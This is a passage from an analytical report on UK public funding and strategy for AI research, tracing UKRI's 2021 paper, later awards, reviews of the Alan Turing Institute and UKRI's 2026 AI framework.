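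The actions that followed were modest. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. The government expected the R&I Programme to help through its "emphasis on AI theory". Theory could well help with safety, for example by explaining why a system fails in unfamiliar conditions. But none of the programme's five aims was specifically about controlling very capable AI, so UKRI could have met all five without funding any research on it.

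### A programme without a budget

The government did not say how much the R&I Programme would cost. It listed more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, but that money was for earlier schemes. It put the programme's launch among its actions for the next 12 months and beyond, and promised a separate delivery plan and indicators to measure progress.

The CBI (2021), which represents British businesses, welcomed the National AI Strategy as a crucial step and called the coming Spending Review "a perfect chance to match rhetoric with action" by delivering the £22 billion that the government had committed to research and development. The University of Birmingham named the regional and national research networks as one of the most anticipated investments. It was also waiting for the Budget and Spending Review, and described what the networks could achieve "if this investment materialises".

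Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, read the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document that shows what the government values. They found that its clearest signal was the priority given to innovation. The strategy was encouraging for researchers because ministers had now endorsed much of what UKRI wanted to do, but universities still could not tell from it how many fellowships or research centres UKRI would be able to fund.

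## What UKRI funded after 2021, and its 2026 strategy

Neither the 2021 paper nor the National AI Strategy included a budget, so universities and companies learned how much money UKRI would put towards its aims mainly from the awards that followed, many of them in 2023 and 2024.

### Skills, responsible AI, business and compute

In October 2023 the government announced £117 million for 12 new AI Centres for Doctoral Training. The first 16 centres had received about £100 million, so funding per centre rose from roughly £6 million to nearly £10 million. But total funding grew by less than a fifth, far short of the fivefold or tenfold expansion of training that the AI Council had suggested.

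The Turing AI Fellowships also continued, but they no longer go mainly to AI specialists. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows, with more than £39 million of government funding, or nearly £2 million each. Three hold fellowships meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK. The other 17 are experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their work. For example, Neil Cummins of the London School of Economics will use it to study more than a million handwritten wills, and Jocelyn Monroe of Oxford will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for spotting extremely rare events.

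This helps train people who use AI without specialising in it, but only those at the top of the research profession. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reported a £200 million government fund for AI skills and adoption in business, which is closer to what the manager of a small firm would need.

UKRI's main award for responsible AI was £31 million in 2023 to Responsible AI UK, a network led by the University of Southampton that funds research and connects the people doing it. Its larger projects include one on police use of AI and one on the limits of language models in medicine and law. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which is part of UKRI, runs a smaller scheme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides. It places researchers in government departments and regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom, to work on subjects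 such as AI safety, intellectual property and public trust. UKRI lists this scheme among its successes and describes what the researchers work on, but does not say whether their work changed any policy.

Innovate UK's BridgeAI, a programme of about £100 million, helps companies in farming, construction, transport and the creative industries adopt AI. It closely matches the scheme for slow adopters of AI that ministers promised in 2021.

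UKRI has also pointed to products that came out of its funding:

- RADAR detects faults in overhead railway lines as they happen, and is now in use on British networks;
- the IXI Brain Atlas, which measures more than 150 structures in brain scans, has supported over 40 clinical trials and more than 10,000 patient visits;
- Nisien.ai attracted investment in March 2025 to develop a tool that detects online harms.

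Like the case studies in the 2021 paper, these are successes that UKRI picked, so they don't show whether the money as a whole was well spent.

In February 2024 the government announced nine AI research hubs, for which UKRI provided £80 million. Some work on mathematics and general methods, and others on a particular field such as healthcare, chemistry or electronics. Newcastle University leads one on edge computing, in which AI runs on or near the device that collects the data instead of in a distant data centre. Two years later, UKRI chose edge computing as a national priority.

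The largest sums went to computing power. The AI Research Resource gives researchers access to supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and DAWN in Cambridge. In July 2025 the government announced up to £250 million, more than twice the cost of the 12 doctoral centres, to expand the resource's cloud computing capacity. In January 2026 it announced £36 million to upgrade DAWN.

### How much of this came from the 2021 paper

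Nearly every award matches one of UKRI's eleven areas, but the areas were broad enough to cover almost any sensible spending on AI. Fewer awards can be linked directly to the 2021 paper.

UKRI still cited the paper on its AI web page in March 2024, and in February 2026 it said that its new strategy built on the paper and responded to technological advances since the review. Both are good evidence that UKRI regarded the paper as the starting point of its AI policy, but neither links a particular grant to the paper.

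UKRI usually links individual awards to newer government plans. It describes the 2026 fellowships as part of its AI programme for the Industrial Strategy, the government's plan for eight sectors of the economy. The cloud computing money comes under a July 2025 compute roadmap. A further £137 million for scientific discovery with AI comes under the AI for Science Strategy, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in November 2025.

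UKRI doesn't mention the National AI R&I Programme in either the 2026 strategy or the announcement, although the doctoral centres, hubs and BridgeAI all fit the programme's five aims. The paper and the programme probably helped UKRI argue for this kind of spending, but it is much harder to tell whether any one of these schemes would have gone unfunded without them.

### The Alan Turing Institute as a convening body

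The National AI Strategy gave the Turing the convening role that UKRI had proposed. Two years later EPSRC commissioned a panel of independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Nick Jennings, to review the institute. The panel worked from May to December 2023, and its findings appear in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024).

The panel began by saying that a national institute should bring together the best people from across the country, be independent of any particular interest, represent the UK abroad, and have a clearly defined role in relation to government. The Turing did some of this well. The panel saw strong evidence of high-quality research, such as a project with the air traffic control service NATS on an AI system that can control a section of airspace. Interviewees from abroad spoke well of the institute's profile and prestige.

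British interviewees were less sure. Some researchers felt disenfranchised, and some saw the Turing as a competitor that did work a single university could have done. The panel also heard the opposite view and did not decide between the two.

The panel said one cause of the mistrust was how the institute was run. Under its founding agreement, the founding universities had a large say, and the trustees were involved in operational decisions. The panel called this structure a "hindrance", as Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024), and wanted a broader board on which no member could veto a decision. The AI Council, a government advisory body, had made a similar complaint about the membership model in January 2021, and the problem continued for at least three more years.

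The panel set four conditions for further core funding, which pays for things like offices, staff and IT:

- a new governance structure;
- clarity about the activities and expected results of the institute's new strategy, which focused on health, the environment, and defence and security;
- a plan for carrying out the strategy;
- a financial plan for the next five years.

The last condition followed from a finding that financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all of its public money. The panel thought the Turing should receive at least £15 million a year, the same as before, if it met the conditions.

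Jean Innes, then chief executive of the institute, replied that it had already rewritten its constitutional documents to meet the panel's main condition. EPSRC replied that an action plan was in place. The government had by then announced £100 million for the institute, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Spread over the five years the panel had recommended, this would be £20 million a year.

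Some of the Turing's problems came from outside the institute. EPSRC's panel noted the lack of an agreed account of how it related to other bodies, including Responsible AI UK and the government's AI Safety Institute. UKRI had funded Responsible AI UK to connect researchers in one part of the field, so by 2023 it was paying two organisations to do overlapping work.

Ministers then changed what they wanted from the Turing. In July 2025 the science secretary wrote to its board proposing that it shift to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that the UK controls. The science minister Lord Vallance told Parliament in September that the institute had made progress but needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects, as Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records. A think tank, the Centre for British Progress, went further, calling for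 the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

The Alan Turing Institute agreed to do more defence work. Its leaders also promised to continue high-impact projects on the environment and healthcare where these served the government's missions and the institute's private funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Computer Weekly reported that the institute also planned a new mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber attacks.

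In April 2026 UKRI published a midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute, in which reviewers praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI backed their call for a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The reviewers also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. UKRI gave the institute and its incoming chief executive until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine.

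On 30 November 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. In *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*, Stan (2026) reports that the institute's new head, George Williamson, has argued that the UK needs its own AI because other countries could cut off access to theirs. In October the institute advertised for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling". The advertisement, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, still lists the environment and fundamental AI research among the institute's missions, so the move to a single purpose looks incomplete.

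The Turing is still the national institute for AI and data science, but its focus on security and defence makes it a poor fit for the role UKRI described in 2021. Secrecy makes open collaboration harder, and many AI researchers work on subjects that have little to do with defence. UKRI now gives itself much of the convening role. In its 2026 strategy, it promises to bring universities, industry and government together, and does not mention the institute.

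### The strategy of February 2026

The government announced the *UKRI AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework* on 19 February 2026, during an international AI summit in India. The government and UKRI both call it UKRI's first AI strategy, as does *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national policies.

UKRI organises the framework around six priorities, each with outcomes that it wants to see by 2031:

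- **New technology.** UKRI will invest in the mathematics, computer science and engineering behind new AI systems, and support young AI companies as they grow.
- **AI in research.** Scientists in all disciplines should have fair access to AI tools, data and computing.
- **Skills.** UKRI will expand doctoral and fellowship routes designed with industry, and offer more training to people outside AI.
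- **Innovation and adoption.** Test sites and demonstration projects should make it faster and cheaper to introduce AI in areas such as the NHS and energy.
- **Responsible and trustworthy AI.** Researchers, regulators and users will work together in single funding programmes to produce systems that are demonstrably safe and fair.
- **Data and infrastructure.** UKRI will help build the AI Research Resource and pay for well-organised data sets.

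UKRI picks five technical fields within the first priority. Explainable AI gives an understandable account of how it reached a result. Human-in-the-loop systems keep a person involved in decisions. Agentic AI carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The other two are edge computing and sustainable AI, which uses less energy and fewer materials.

### The 2021 and 2026 documents compared

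| | 2021 paper | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Eleven areas: four kinds of research and innovation, and seven supporting conditions | Six areas, with business adoption and the use of AI in research each given its own heading |
| Money | More than £1 billion in existing projects, with no new funding | £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 |
| Choice of fields | "Next-generation" AI in general, and eight broad fields of application | Five technical fields, five scientific priorities and the eight sectors of the Industrial Strategy |
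| Measures of success | No targets or deadlines | Outcomes for 2031, without numbers |

UKRI's 2026 strategy covers most of the same subjects as the 2021 paper. The change of emphasis is clearest in adoption, for which UKRI lists eight actions, twice as many as for any other priority. One is to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and cyber defence, whereas the 2021 paper treated defence and security as one of eight fields of application. Public engagement is no longer a separate area and appears mainly as a specialist skill.

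UKRI has also widened its view of responsible AI. In the foreword, Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair, lists malicious use and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) among the issues UKRI must consider. Neither was among the areas in the 2021 paper. The framework supports research on safety and assurance but sets aside no specific sum for it, so how much changes will depend on the funding calls UKRI issues. UKRI also says it may require the projects it funds to use responsible AI tools and training "where appropriate", a cautious version of the principles for researchers that Solloway described to the Lords in 2020.

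UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030 comes to £400 million a year. If the projects in the 2021 portfolio lasted five years on average, UKRI was then spending a little over £200 million a year, so spending would have nearly doubled before inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2021 total included projects that merely used AI, and the new one leaves out AI spending in the rest of UKRI's budget. UKRI calls AI its biggest single investment area for the period, but £1.6 billion is only about 4% of the £38.6 billion that UKRI received in the 2025 Spending Review.

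UKRI does not control how all of the total is spent. According to the UK Government, the total includes work that UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, and this part may change as plans are completed. In its announcement, UKRI gave sums for only three projects, on scientific discovery, cloud computing and DAWN. These add up to as much as £423 million, and the government had already announced all three. A university deciding whether to hire would need to know how much of the rest is open to competition, but the framework does not break down the total.

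By naming five fields in its 2026 strategy, UKRI gave researchers a clearer signal than in 2021 and made it harder for itself to spread money thinly. UKRI says it chose areas of British strength and potential, but gives no evidence for its choices. The case for explainable and sustainable AI seems good because the benefits go largely to the public and companies may invest too little. The case for agentic AI is less obvious because the largest AI companies are already developing it with far more money than UKRI has. Public funding could still be useful for research on testing and controlling such systems. UKRI also promises to maintain core disciplines such as software development and data science, which gives it some protection if it has chosen the wrong fields.

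**Measures of success.** The 2031 date is an improvement on the 2021 paper, but most of the outcomes would be hard to check. UKRI expects "greater numbers" of certain kinds of leader and "measurable productivity gains" without giving a starting point or a target, so a small gain could count as success. Whether the UK is a "global leader" in explainable AI will depend on the measure. DSIT's *AI for Science Strategy*, for example, ranks the country fourth for the quality of its AI research but third as a destination for elite AI researchers.

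### Delivery and outside criticism

UKRI said in the framework that it would "shortly" publish a delivery plan and update it regularly. In *First ever framework for AI in the UK*, the patent and trade mark firm Marks & Clerk welcomed the choice of fields but wrote that delivery would be key. UKRI does not appear to have published a separate AI plan by early December 2026. It does have a general delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, with outcomes for monitoring its progress that year, and it has promised quarterly updates on upcoming work. The updates will help applicants, but an AI plan with budgets and targets would make it much easier to judge UKRI's use of the £1.6 billion.

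Independent assessments have so far covered parts of UKRI's AI work, and the reviews of the Turing are the most thorough. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* found that many researchers and innovators struggled to get suitable training despite substantial investment. It described training provision as fragmented and recommended that UKRI coordinate it. The Caucus receives UKRI funding, so it is unlikely to criticise UKRI unfairly. UKRI's plans for professional development and wider access to training would address the problem if they also made existing courses easier to find.

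Before UKRI published its framework, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, made a broader criticism. In *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, it argued that British policy did too much to increase the supply of AI technology and too little to find out what the public needed from it. This criticism of national policy also applies to much of what UKRI had funded. The new emphasis on adoption partly answers it, because a test site in a hospital can show whether a system helps patients. But UKRI and the government still choose the priorities, and the framework gives the public no formal part in choosing them.

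UKRI is also no longer the only public body that researchers and companies need to watch. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor announced a major package to spread AI use across the country, help British AI firms grow and protect the UK from threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). UKRI based its framework on the government's 2025 plans, and will probably have to adjust the delivery plan to fit this package too.
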